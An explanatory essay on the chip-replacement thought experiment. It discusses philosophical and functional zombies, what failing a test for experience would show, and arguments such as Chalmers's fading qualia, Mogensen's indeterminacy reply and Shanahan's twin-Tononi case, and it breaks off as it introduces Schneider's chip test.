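# The chip-replacement thought experiment and whether failing a test for experience makes someone a philosophical zombie

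## The replacement case, zombies and tests for experience

In the chip-replacement thought experiment, surgeons replace one neuron in a human brain with a silicon chip that receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs. They replace a second neuron, and later whole regions, until no neurons are left. The patient stays awake, and at each stage someone asks whether their experience has changed, such as whether colours look as bright as before or a headache still hurts. Philosophers have discussed versions of this case since at least 1980, mostly to find out whether consciousness depends on the material of a brain or on how its parts work together. One of them, David Chalmers, used it to argue that a silicon copy of a conscious brain would be conscious too. Another, Susan Schneider, proposed carrying out a similar procedure as a real test of whether chips can support experience.

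A philosophical zombie is a being exactly like a conscious person in body and behaviour but with no experience. Someone who undergoes the operation might fail a test for experience by saying that an experience has gone, or by not mentioning one when asked. Whether this means they have become a zombie, or always were one, depends on several distinctions that people blur in everyday talk about consciousness.

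### What each chip has to do

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) describes how surgeons would replace a brain's neurons with chips. The first chip sits among living cells, which signal to one another electrically and chemically, so it needs tiny transducers to turn incoming electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal, and effectors turn the result into the outputs the neuron would have produced. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, the surgeons can remove the converters between the two chips and link them digitally. As the replaced patch grows, biochemical mechanisms remain only along its edge, and by the end they play no essential part anywhere in the brain. The eyes, ears and muscles stay connected throughout. If the glial cells, which surround the neurons, turn out to contribute to the processing,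 the surgeons replace those as well.

A chip that replaces a neuron only has to preserve what Chalmers calls the functional organization of the brain. This organization consists of a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and a set of rules. The rules determine how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on inputs from outside, and how the outputs depend on those states. In symbols, if s_i(t) is the state of component i at moment t, and x(t) is the outside input, then s_i(t+1) = f_i(s_1(t), ..., s_n(t), x(t)). The chip that replaces neuron i needs a state to match each relevant state of the neuron, and it has to follow the same rule f_i. The description does not specify what the components are made of.

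It follows that the rest of the brain carries on as before. Suppose that at the moment of the swap the chip is in the state that corresponds to the neuron's. Every other cell then receives the same inputs as it would have without the swap, and so moves into the same state. The whole brain is again in a state corresponding to the one it would have been in, so the same reasoning applies at every later moment. The mouth muscles get the same commands, and the patient who would have said that the headache was no better still says so. This argument assumes nothing about what the patient feels.

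Two systems are functional isomorphs if they have the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, and are in corresponding states at the time. Chalmers notes that without the requirement of corresponding states, a person's sleeping twin might count as sharing their organization while plainly not sharing their experiences. The grain matters because almost any two brains match if they are described coarsely enough, for instance as two hemispheres that affect each other. Chalmers asks for a description fine enough to determine all of a system's behavioural dispositions, which are its tendencies to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. He thinks the level of single neurons probably suffices.

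To the objection that nobody could ever perform such an operation, Chalmers replies that technical difficulty is different from impossibility under the laws of nature, and that people already wear prosthetic limbs. A more serious worry is that neurons may do something that no chip can compute. In that case, he says, silicon isomorphs could not exist, but his claim about what isomorphs experience would be unaffected. The worry would still matter for an operation on a real patient, because a chip that falls slightly short of its neuron could change what the patient says for reasons unrelated to experience.

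### Experience, judgment and report

A subject has phenomenal consciousness, or simply experience, when there is something it is like for that subject, as when someone sees red or feels thirst. A particular experience, such as a pain, is a phenomenal state. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, concedes that he cannot define the notion without circularity and can only point to the phenomenon. Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, defines it with positive and negative examples. The positive examples include sights, pains, a tune imagined in the head, sudden fear on the road and dreams. The negative examples include the growth of one's fingernails and one's readiness to answer "twenty-four" to "six times four" before anyone has asked. Phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive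 examples share and the negative ones lack. Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves open whether a subject can report every experience. If the definition required experiences to be reportable, a subject who reported nothing would have no experience by stipulation, which would leave nothing to investigate.

Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness. A state is access-conscious when its content is poised for use in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. He gives speech the least weight because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states, though he adds that speech is often the best practical guide to them. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, takes "poised" to mean disposed, so that access depends on what a system tends to do with a content, whether or not it is doing it at the moment. Attempts to define zombies by their dispositions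 use the same idea.

Patients with blindsight show why one might distinguish experience from access. They have damage to the primary visual cortex, and when an experimenter flashes a line in the blind part of their visual field, they say they saw nothing. Yet when told to guess whether the line was vertical or horizontal, some of them guess reliably. They have taken in the information but cannot reason from it or act on it unprompted, and on the usual view they do not experience the line either. Because both experience and access are missing, it is hard to tell them apart, so Block imagines a patient who learns to prompt himself. This "superblindsighter" simply knows that there is an X in his blind field, as some people know the time without looking at a clock, and says that he does not see it. If we take him at his word, he has access to the information without the visual experience. Block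 does not claim that any such patient exists.

The distinction between experience and access is still in dispute. Liad Mudrik and colleagues argued in 2025 that it is conceptually confused, and proposed calling a state conscious only if it meets both an access condition and a condition of potential phenomenal character. Phillips (2026), in *In defense of a distinction*, replies that Block's claim that experience can occur without access may be false, but that redefining a word cannot refute it. That reply seems right for the study of tests, because a researcher who defines "experience" as requiring access can no longer ask whether experience ever occurs without it.

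An introspective judgment is a subject's judgment about their own current experience, whether or not they say it aloud. It is a step between having an experience and talking about it. Another of Block's examples shows how the three can occur at different times. Someone deep in conversation realizes at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On Block's account, they were experiencing the noise all along, but it became available to their thinking only at noon. At that point they may judge merely that there is a drill outside. They may also make the introspective judgment that they are hearing it and have been hearing it. Suppose they don't want to interrupt, so they mention the drill ten minutes later. The experience may then have started at half past eleven, while the judgment came at noon and the spoken report at ten past.

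Judgment and speech can clearly differ, since a person can notice a headache and not mention it, but it is less certain that experience and judgment can. Some researchers think that people experience only what they attend to, and they would say that this person began to experience the drill only at noon. Schwitzgebel leaves unattended sensations, such as the feeling of one's feet in one's shoes, off his list of examples because the matter is disputed. Block bases his reading on introspection, which he treats as the starting point for understanding experience but not the final authority.

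### Philosophical and functional zombies

A philosophical zombie is physically identical to a conscious human, and so behaves identically, but it has no experience at all, and there is nothing it is like to be one. Its neurons fire when the human's do, and it winces at a pin and complains of headaches. Odd behaviour is therefore not a sign that something is a philosophical zombie. In *zombies on the web*, Chalmers remarks that film zombies, by contrast, typically have behavioural impairments and that there may be something it tastes like for them to eat flesh.

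Philosophers insist that a zombie be physically identical to a conscious person because zombies usually appear in an argument against physicalism, the view that the physical facts settle all the facts, including those about minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* explains that many physicalists accept that a being might match a human in behaviour and function and still lack experience. This is consistent with physicalism, since the being might differ from the human in some physical respect that matters. A complete physical duplicate without experience would be a serious problem for physicalism, because it would have every physical feature of a conscious person and still not be conscious.

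For that argument, zombies need only be possible in a very broad sense, such as logical possibility, which means that a description of one contains no contradiction. Whether zombies are even logically possible is controversial. Few people, if any, think that zombies exist. Even dualists, who hold that experience is something beyond the physical, can agree that under our laws of nature any physical duplicate of a conscious person would also be conscious.

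A functional zombie has the same functional organization as a conscious human but is made of different material, such as silicon chips instead of neurons, and has no experience. The replacement case could produce a functional zombie but not a philosophical zombie in the strict sense, because a patient with chips in place of neurons is no longer physically identical to the human before the operation. Partway through, the patient might also be a zombie in only one respect, for example lacking visual experience but still feeling pain.

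Discussions of functional zombies are usually about what the laws of nature allow. Some philosophers use the mere logical possibility of such beings to argue against theories that equate consciousness with functioning, but the replacement case concerns what would happen to a patient in the actual world. Chalmers therefore sets logical possibility aside. He argues that being able to describe a silicon brain without experience is no more evidence that a real one would lack it than being able to describe a world without relativity is evidence that Einstein was wrong.

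Philosophers disagree about whether a silicon isomorph would have experience in the actual world. Those who think consciousness needs the right biochemistry expect that it would not. Chalmers denies that functional zombies could exist there, because he thinks a rational person whose experience was fading could hardly remain wrong about it throughout. Block thinks a robot computationally identical to a person but without experience is at least conceptually possible. He also thinks no one knows enough to judge whether something without experience could really play the same role in a mind.

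Intuition does not help much. Block pointed out that the population of China, suitably organized, could realize the functional organization of a brain, and he found it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. Chalmers finds it just as strange that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, yet they do. Since intuitions conflict and there is no agreed theory, a test would be useful.

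### Passing and failing

A phenomenal test is any procedure for telling whether a subject has phenomenal states. Researchers have proposed such tests for patients with brain injuries, animals and machines. In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) judge most of them to be of limited use and find that many of the populations where a test matters most have none. They treat validation as a basic difficulty. To check a test for experience directly, one would already have to know which subjects have experience.

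A useful test for experience may provide strong evidence when a subject passes but very little when a subject fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of conscious subjects and 1 per cent of subjects without experience pass a demanding test, such as a long conversation about what dreams and pains are like. A pass is then strong evidence of experience, because conscious subjects are thirty times as likely to pass. A failure is very weak evidence against experience, because 70 per cent of conscious subjects also fail, including infants and most animals, compared with 99 per cent of subjects without experience.

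Now suppose that 99 per cent of conscious subjects pass an easy test, such as responding to sound at all, and that 70 per cent of subjects without experience, many of them simple machines, pass it too. Passing is then weak evidence of experience, but a subject without experience is thirty times as likely to fail as a conscious one. Showing that passing a test is good evidence of experience therefore doesn't show that failing it is good evidence of absence. The second claim needs a separate argument about how often subjects with experience would fail.

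In the replacement case, "failing" is ambiguous. The patient may report a loss, saying that some experience has gone or changed. For instance, after surgeons replace part of the visual cortex, the patient says that the left half of the room has disappeared, or that the red blanket now looks grey. To say this, the patient has to remember how things were, judge that they are different now, and put that judgment into words. So at least those capacities still work, whatever has happened to the visual experience.

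A patient may instead fail the test by not reporting an experience when an examiner probes for one. For example, the examiner holds coffee under the patient's nose and asks about the smell, and the patient stays silent, talks about something else, or answers "nothing", as the blindsight patient does. If the patient adds that there was a smell before the last chip went in, they are reporting a loss. Otherwise they have not claimed that anything changed, and the process that leads from smelling coffee to reporting it could have stopped at any stage. The patient may have no experience of the smell. They may have the experience without having formed a judgment about it, if Block is right about the drill, or they may have formed the judgment and be unable or unwilling to speak. Block takes the patient's word when he discusses blindsight, but he expressly declines to assume that "if you don't say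 it you haven't got it".

He returns to the difficulty in *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience*, where he asks how to separate the neural basis of experience from the machinery that lets people report it. He describes a seemingly straightforward method: find the neural basis of experience in clear cases, where subjects are completely confident and nobody has reason to doubt them, then look for the same basis where subjects cannot report experience. That method is hard to apply to a patient with chips for neurons, because the chips have replaced the tissue researchers would look for.

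A person who fails the test by reporting a loss of experience might be giving evidence that chips do not support experience, or only that these chips do not do quite what the neurons did. If the failure is a missing report, it might be evidence that an experience is absent, or only that it went unreported. Concluding from either failure that the person is a philosophical zombie would take much more evidence, because a philosophical zombie lacks every experience, not just the one the examiner asked about, and by definition answers the examiner exactly as its conscious double would. It remains to be seen whether any failure could support that conclusion, and whether the answer changes if a zombie is defined as someone who lacks a certain disposition rather than someone who lacks experience at a given moment.

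## Would a person notice experience fading?

As long as every chip does exactly what its neuron did, the patient says at every stage that the colours are as bright as ever. People who think chips can support experience take this answer to be true, but people who think only living brain tissue can support it have to say that the patient is losing experience without being able to tell anyone, or without even noticing. Much of the argument about the replacement case is about whether either could happen to someone who is awake, attentive and sane.

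### Early versions

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program could never by itself give a machine a mind, because brains have causal powers that programs lack. In a commentary on Searle's paper, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined chips gradually replacing the cells in Searle's brain, each with the same inputs and outputs as what it replaced. Pylyshyn wrote that Searle would probably go on talking as before but, by Searle's own theory, would at some point stop meaning anything by it. Steven Savitt discussed a similar case in another short reply to Searle, and Tom Cuda used one in "Against Neural Chauvinism" (1985), which argued against the view that a mind requires neurons.

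In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a patient who could check each step of the replacement. A robot surgeon measures a thin layer of the brain, writes a program that simulates it, and gives the patient a button that switches between the tissue and the simulation. The surgeon removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer only when the patient can find no difference. Moravec meant the button to be reassuring, but if the simulation is accurate, the patient will find no difference whatever happens to their experience.

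### Zuboff's gadget

In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff argues that a person's experience could not change at all if a surgeon replaced a chunk of their brain with a gadget of wires and transistors that had exactly the same causal relations with the rest. We would know, without observing anything, that the person would speak, act and think as they would have without the surgery. But if the gadget could make things look different to them, or make them blind, they might well say so, and we could not be certain that they would carry on as usual. Since we are certain, Zuboff concludes that the gadget must preserve the experience too. The same reasoning applies to each further chunk, until gadgets make up the whole brain.

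In a more vivid version, a mad surgeon puts a gadget in place of only the left half of a sleeping person's visual cortex, which handles the right side of the visual field. All the next day the person treats things on both sides as looking the same. If the gadget produced a strange "transistory" look, or no look at all, half of a page would look normal to the person and the other half would not, yet they would judge that the halves matched, which Zuboff finds absurd.

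The half-replaced brain also helps him answer a familiar objection. It seems possible to imagine someone who has seen red things as blue and blue things as red since birth, yet reacts to colours as everyone else does. But this works only if the swap is complete and extends to memory and imagination. A gadget in one half of the visual cortex would swap colours on only one side of the visual field. They would clash with the colours on the other side and with those the person remembered, and the person would have to overlook the clash.

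The argument moves from certainty about behaviour to certainty about experience, and that step is weak. The speech centre receives its usual impulses, so we know that the person will not say "I am blind". But it would receive those impulses whether or not the person saw anything. Someone who thinks that experience depends on brain tissue can accept that people normally report blindness when they go blind, because going blind normally changes the impulses that reach the speech centre. The gadget holds those impulses constant, so in this case a person might go blind without reporting it. Zuboff regards this as a contradiction, because the person would be honestly reporting sight on the basis of sight they did not have. The result is strange, but it is a contradiction only if seeing is defined by its effects on the rest of the mind, which his opponents deny.

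### Searle's three outcomes

Searle returned to the case in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) and described three things that might happen to the patient. In the first, the chips work and the patient's mental life goes on as before. In the second, the patient keeps their whole mental life but slowly loses the ability to act on it, until they are paralysed and the doctors think they have no mind. In the third, which philosophers discuss most, the patient's experience gradually shrinks to nothing while their behaviour stays the same. As their sight fades, the doctors hold up a red object and ask what they see. The patient wants to cry out that they are going blind, but hears their own voice say, outside their control, "I see a red object in front of me."

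Searle's patient notices the loss but cannot report it. Chalmers objects that nothing in the patient's head could notice it. The remaining neurons are in the same states they would have been in without the chips, and those states supported ordinary thoughts about a red object. Searle can hardly attribute the new thoughts to the chips, since on his view chips may not think at all. The horror, the wish to cry out and the belief "I can't see anything" would therefore have to exist without any corresponding change in how the brain works. Only a very strong kind of dualist, who holds that thoughts can change independently of the brain, could accept that.

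The objection seems sound as long as the chips preserve the brain's functional organization. If they do not, the patient may well have new thoughts and may be trapped as Searle describes, but the case is then closer to the one in which he imagines the patient paralysed. Chalmers sets paralysis aside because a paralysed patient no longer has the same functional organization as before. If the chips do preserve that organization, a patient who loses experience must therefore lose it without noticing.

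### The fading qualia argument

Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely. His main argument is about "qualia", a word philosophers use for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person has no experience. Call it Robot.
2. Between the person and Robot there is a series of systems, each with one more neuron replaced than the last, and all of them are functional isomorphs of the person.
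3. Somewhere along the series, experience either vanishes suddenly or fades by degrees.
4. It is implausible that replacing one neuron would make rich experience vanish.
5. If experience fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything it experiences.
6. It is implausible that such a being could exist.
7. So the supposition about Robot is probably false, and a silicon isomorph of a conscious person would be conscious.

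Chalmers calls the being in the middle Joe and puts him at a basketball game. The original person sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a roaring crowd and has a throbbing headache. Joe sees tepid pink and murky brown, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge. But he exclaims about the vivid uniforms, complains about the noise and claims to see many subtly different reds where he experiences a single shade. If judging is a matter of how the brain works, he also believes all this, so he is not lying, and nothing could correct him.

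Chalmers argues that the laws of nature very likely do not allow for Joe, given what we know of conscious people, though he accepts that there is probably no contradiction in the idea of Joe. The argument does not prove that silicon can support experience, and he doesn't claim that it does. He compares the case to Schrödinger's cat, which every interpretation of quantum mechanics has to account for, even though it does not settle which interpretation is right. Someone can still deny that silicon could support experience if they accept either that experience would disappear suddenly or that someone like Joe could exist. Chalmers's reasoning also commits him to saying that Block's suitably organized population of China would be conscious, because surgeons could in principle replace the neurons with tiny people instead of chips.

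Chalmers allows that experience might fade gradually to nothing as neurons are replaced, but he argues that the people in between, whose experience has only partly faded, are a problem for this view. Some readers have taken his argument for a version of an old puzzle about heaps of sand. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, so by repetition a single grain ought to be a heap. Similarly, if replacing one neuron never destroys consciousness, then replacing all of them cannot. Chalmers replies that he never assumes that replacing one neuron makes no such difference.

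### Could one neuron make the difference?

Chalmers rejects sudden loss for two main reasons. The point at which it happened, such as halfway through the operation, would be arbitrary. Sudden loss would also require a jump in the laws of nature, whereas in every known fundamental law one quantity depends smoothly on another. If a single neuron seemed to make the difference, surgeons could replace it a few molecules at a time, and whether someone had a whole field of vision would then depend on a few molecules.

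Small causes sometimes have large and abrupt effects. Aides, in *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, imagines a vase hanging from a rope that someone cuts one molecule at a time. At some point the rope gives way and the vase smashes. Sebastián and Martínez (2024) offered a similar mathematical example, which Mogensen (2025) discusses in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Let H be the vividness of experience and let L be a quantity that falls as the number of active neurons falls. Suppose vividness changes over time according to dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵. Vividness is steady when the right-hand side is zero. This happens at H = 0, and the stable value above zero is given by H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L))/2. This value of H is about 1.41 when L is 2 and about 0.71 when L is −0.25. If L falls any further, the square root is no longer a real number, the only steady value left is zero,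 and experience collapses. The loss of one more neuron could then end an experience that was still fairly vivid.

Mogensen answers that nobody has given a reason to think that vividness follows such an equation. He adds that even here H passes through every value on its way down to zero, and that nothing in the example determines whether the fall is fast or slow. The vase also passes through every height between the ceiling and the floor. In the example with numbers, vividness has already halved before the collapse begins, so the patient would still have a good deal of fading to overlook. Examples of this kind do show that an abrupt loss need not break any law of nature, but they mostly shorten the time the patient spends with faded experience, as Joe does, rather than eliminate it.

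Chalmers also finds it bizarre that a surgeon could make a field of experience blink on and off by switching one neuron for its chip and back again. Mogensen thinks Chalmers dismisses this possibility too quickly. Some researchers have evidence that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, nobody would notice the gaps, because nobody is conscious during them.

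### Could Joe be so wrong?

People lose experience by degrees as they fall asleep, but they do not then believe that they are wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog's experience of colour is poorer than a human's, and its eyes and brain also distinguish fewer colours. In both cases, Chalmers points out, a difference in experience comes with a difference in functioning. Joe's functioning has not changed at all, so he can still tell apart the shades that look alike to him. Some patients with brain damage insist that they can see when they are blind, but Chalmers attributes this to damaged reasoning, and Joe's reasoning is unimpaired.

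Block questioned this last claim in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023). The processes Joe uses to judge his own experience produce the wrong judgment every time, and it would be natural to call that a malfunction. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because his brain is organized exactly like a healthy brain. But the dispute is about whether organization is all that matters, so Chalmers can't rely on organization to show that Joe is healthy. Mogensen accepts the objection but suspects that someone will find a way to repair the argument, since something about Joe is obviously bizarre.

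The premise that people like Joe don't exist rests on the empirical generalization that conscious people who are rational and paying attention usually judge their experiences roughly correctly. There is a lot of evidence for this, but all of it comes from people with neurons, whose experience and functioning change together. Nobody has observed what happens when functioning stays fixed and only the material changes. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, suggests that this may be just the situation in which we should expect introspection to fail. The generalization therefore gives some reason to doubt that Joe could exist, but less than it would if he were an unusual person with neurons.

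Chalmers has a second argument, in which the failure to notice is more dramatic. If Robot's experience differs from the person's, two systems in the series must differ in no more than a tenth of their makeup and yet have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could build the silicon circuit that accounts for the difference and install it in the person's head as a backup, with a switch. Suppose the person is looking at a red apple that would look blue with the silicon circuit. As someone flips the switch back and forth, the colour "dances" between red and blue, but the person staring at it notices nothing. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers considered this the stronger of his two arguments, even against the idea that silicon has no experience at all, but he now prefers the argument about Joe.

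Someone who loses colour over many months might not notice because they have forgotten how bright it used to be. The switch rules out that explanation, since the two experiences come within a second of each other. But to notice a change, a person has to compare the present with a memory, and the switch affects neither the stored memory nor the process of comparison. Both sides accept that the person notices nothing, since this follows from the set-up. They disagree about whether such a large change could be taking place. Chalmers adds that if it could, the colours people see might be changing all the time, since the molecules in their brains constantly change in ways that make no difference to how the brain works.

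Aides doubts that the person would necessarily notice nothing. If brains are noisy, the neural circuit and its silicon copy would soon drift into slightly different states, and switching between them could produce a pattern that neither would produce alone. The person might react to that pattern, but they would react in the same way to switching between two circuits made of neurons, so the reaction would not show whether the silicon had changed their experience of the apple's colour.

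### Neither conscious nor unconscious

The choice between sudden loss and fading assumes that each patient in the series either has a certain experience or lacks it, which Mogensen denies. There is no exact proportion of living neurons that the active matter in a head must contain for its activity to count as brain activity. If experience is a certain kind of brain activity, as water is H₂O, then there is no fact about whether some patients in the middle of the series are conscious.

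On this view, the colours never grow paler. The early patients have the original vivid experience of the basketball game, the late ones do not, and for those in between it is indeterminate whether they have it. Nobody at any stage has a different experience, such as a pink one. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace it with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some point it becomes unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but it never becomes a bronze of somebody else.

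One way to make this precise is to consider every acceptable way of replacing a vague line with a sharp one. A statement is true if it holds for all of these lines, and closer to the truth the more of them it holds for. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operation has 1,000 steps and that an acceptable line for "brain" can fall anywhere between step 400 and step 600. After 300 steps, it is true that the patient has the vivid experience. After 500 steps, that statement holds for about half of the acceptable lines, and after 700 it is false. It is not true of any step that the patient had the experience before it and lacked it afterwards. So no single neuron makes the difference, and it is never true of a patient, as it is of Joe, that he is both conscious and wrong about his experience.

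Patients partway through the replacement still insist that they are conscious. Mogensen does not find this troubling, because the generalization about accurate judgment concerns people who are conscious, and no one has studied an undisputed borderline case. Many philosophers, including Searle and Chalmers, believe that there could be no such case, since there either is or isn't something it is like to be someone. Mogensen replies that consciousness evolved by small steps from single cells, which makes a sharp beginning hard to believe. He adds that anyone who thinks consciousness is brain activity has every reason to think its limits are vague, so insisting on sharp limits comes close to assuming that this view is wrong.

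Some philosophers hold that vague words have sharp limits that nobody can discover, so they would have to accept that vivid experience ends when one particular neuron is replaced. To make this less shocking, Mogensen imagines writing the sentence "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" again and again in pencil, pressing more and more lightly. The writing grows fainter, but it still describes the socks as brightly colored until there is no sentence left. In the same way, the process that carries an experience might decay while the things it represents look as vivid as before. When people attend to their experience of a yellow shirt, they mostly attend to the shirt itself, so they would notice little or nothing of this decay.

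This defence faces a problem if the surgeons replace the neurons in a certain order. Suppose they first replace all the neurons that carry visual information and no others. If experience is brain activity, the patient would seem to lose sight but keep hearing and smell. The patient would then be definitely conscious, blind and unaware of being blind, which is as problematic as Joe's case. To avoid this, Mogensen must also assume holism, the view that the neural activity carrying sounds and smells produces experience only as part of a single pattern across the brain. Replacing the visual neurons then makes it less clear whether the whole pattern counts as brain activity. The patient may still have the entire original experience, or may be a borderline case of consciousness, but does not lose sight alone.

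Holism would explain why a person's experiences at any one time seem to belong to a single whole, and Chalmers himself accepts a form of it. Others reject it because they think visual experience arises from local activity at the back of the brain. But such activity need not be available for introspection, so on their theory even healthy people might have experiences they cannot judge accurately. That would also undermine the case against Joe. In an earlier version of the paper, *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Mogensen admitted that he went back and forth on whether to believe in holism.

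His reply implies that silicon can carry part of a person's experience if enough neurons remain, which supporters of biological theories may not welcome. A patient whose visual cortex consists entirely of chips still has visual experiences, provided that enough of the brain remains for the whole pattern to count as brain activity. The reply does show that someone can reject silicon consciousness without accepting either sudden loss or Joe, but only if consciousness depends on the brain as a whole and has either borderline cases or a hidden sharp limit.

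### The replaced defender of integrated information theory

Unnoticed fading also follows from integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. In this theory, how conscious a system is depends on Φ (phi), which measures how far the whole influences its parts while each part still does its own job. A system needs physical feedback between its parts to have any Φ. Two systems can give the same outputs for the same inputs and yet differ in Φ, if one contains feedback loops and the other passes signals only forwards. Because each transistor in an ordinary computer depends on just a few others, Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch hold that a computer running a perfect simulation of a human brain would experience nothing.

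*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) makes Tononi the patient. Tiny robots enter his brain without his knowledge and send each neuron's inputs to an outside computer, which calculates the neuron's response and sends it back. As the computer takes over more neurons, it also takes over the connections between them. Chips physically connected in the same way as the neurons might preserve the feedback, and with it Φ. In Shanahan's version, however, software gradually replaces the physical feedback, so by Tononi's theory his experience gradually disappears.

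The replacement ends with "Twin Tononi", who still defends the theory and insists that he is conscious. Someone shows him a scan of his head in which all the neurons are inactive. He can refuse to believe the scan, but it is accurate. He can conclude that he is not conscious, but Tononi and Koch have written that their own consciousness is the one thing they are absolutely certain of, and the twin will be just as certain of his for corresponding reasons. His remaining option is to give up the claim that a simulated brain cannot be conscious. The real Tononi would have to tell him that he is wrong and is a functional zombie.

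Shanahan then asks how the real Tononi knows that he is not in the same position. By Tononi's own theory, he is conscious because his brain has a high Φ, but he has never measured it, and it plays no part in causing him to say that he is conscious. If a machine could measure its own Φ and engineers replaced its parts with digital ones, the measurement would drop to a low value, and the machine would correctly report that it was no longer conscious. People can't measure their own Φ or tell from the inside whether it has dropped, so if the theory is right, they can't notice their experience fading.

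In a harsher variation, experimenters turn Tononi into his digital twin, torture the twin, and then restore his original brain with its memories updated. Tononi now remembers being tortured. His theory implies that this memory is false, because nobody felt anything during the torture. He could consistently say this and still complain that the false memory is bad enough. So the experimenters offer him $10,000 to go through it again, and promise to erase the memory before they restore his brain. If his theory is right, he would get the money without anyone feeling the torture, but Shanahan predicts that nobody would accept the offer.

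He is probably right about that, but refusing the money would not show that the theory is false. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that they would feel nothing could still sensibly refuse to risk torture for $10,000. The case does show that a defender of the theory must accept that sincere and intelligent statements about one's own experience can be entirely false, and needs some reason to think that their own statements are not. Shanahan would keep Φ as a useful measure and drop the claim that it settles in advance which machines could be conscious. He does not want to reject the theory outright or to defend functionalism.

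### Can a chip do everything a neuron does?

All these arguments assume that a chip can take a neuron's place without changing anything else. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2016) and Rosa Cao (2022), both cited by Mogensen, give reasons to think that the laws of nature may not permit this, and that only neurons and similar cells can be organized as a brain is.

Schwitzgebel summarizes Cao's reasons. The speed of a signal depends on the length of the fibres it travels along, and small differences in timing can have large effects. A neuron's membrane contains tens of thousands of channels that respond to different chemicals. Nitric oxide passes straight through the membrane and acts on structures inside the cell. Blood flow and the chemicals in the blood also matter. Many changes build up inside a neuron over a long time before they affect its signals. A chip would have to reproduce the consequences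 of all this, and Schwitzgebel concludes that probably only another biological neuron could. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) similarly argues that a perfect silicon duplicate of a human being, living in oxygen-rich air, would breathe out silicon dioxide, the main ingredient of sand.

Cao also argues that even if an all-silicon brain were possible, it might be impossible to make neurons and chips work together as the intermediate stages require. Robot could then exist, but there would be no series of isomorphs leading to it, so Joe would not exist.

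Chalmers can answer the first problem as he answers the worry about uncomputable neurons, by saying that his claim covers only isomorphs that can exist. This restriction protects the claim but makes it less interesting, because if only neurons can do what neurons do, the claim has no implications for silicon. He replies to the second problem that if gradual replacement works for some materials and not for others, it would be arbitrary to say that only the materials that allow it can preserve experience.

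A different reply is that the chips do not need to be perfect. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, consider the objection that brains vary continuously while digital chips have to round numbers off. In a chaotic system, even a tiny rounding error grows until the copy behaves quite differently from the original. The atmosphere is chaotic, so forecasts of the weather on a particular day soon go wrong, but computers still reproduce how storms form, how large they grow and how fast they move. A digital brain might likewise depart from the original's exact course and still keep whatever matters for consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig add that it might not, but that anyone who thinks so needs to support that view with an argument or an experiment.

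This helps the fading qualia argument, because Joe does not have to use exactly the words the original person would have used. He only has to remain a sensible person who says the sort of thing that person would say, and who claims to see bright colours that he does not see. Cao's details therefore defeat the argument only if leaving some of them out of the chip would change the patient's general abilities and judgments. Some omissions may well do that, and engineers could then try to build those details into the chip. Other details may have no more effect on those abilities and judgments than the exact timing of a gust of wind.

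Schwitzgebel offers another partial reply to Cao. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, so it would be surprising if only Earth contained conscious beings, or if conscious beings elsewhere had neurons like ours in every fine detail. So consciousness probably does not require those details. It doesn't follow that silicon chips would suffice, because evolution might always produce cells with some feature that chips lack.

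Some biological views do not depend on what chips can compute. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, hold that a living body that maintains itself is the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject, so a machine can at best mimic one. On such a view, more accurate chips would not help. The replacement case is still awkward for this view because the patient's heart, lungs and gut remain alive throughout, and it is not obvious how much of a person has to be living tissue. A defender could borrow Mogensen's reply, since "living" is as vague as "brain".

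Klatzmann and Doerig think that anyone who says biology matters has to choose between two claims. One is that living tissue matters for consciousness even though a good enough chip would process information the same way. A patient with such a chip would behave identically in every experiment, so none could support the claim that their experience had gone. The other is that living tissue does something no chip can. Scientists can investigate this claim, but its supporters have to show both that the ability is unique to living things and that consciousness depends on it. For example, research has linked the way neurons combine signals in their branches to consciousness, but nobody has shown that only living cells can do this.

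If a good enough chip processes information just as the tissue did, the patient has no way to notice a loss of experience. Those who believe in the loss must then either accept that someone like Joe is possible or find a way to avoid that conclusion, as Mogensen tries to do. If no chip can do what the tissue did, the patient may well notice that something is wrong and say so. But they would be noticing the effects of a chip that does a different job from the neuron it replaced, while the fading qualia argument assumes a chip that does the same job.

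## Schneider's chip test

Chalmers imagined chips that do exactly what neurons do. Susan Schneider considers the chips that engineers might actually put into people's heads, which will probably work somewhat differently from neurons. She thinks surgeons could use them to find out whether chips can support experience. She proposed this in a TEDx talk, explained it in June 2016 in a reply on Schwitzgebel's blog, and developed it in her book *Artificial You* (2019).

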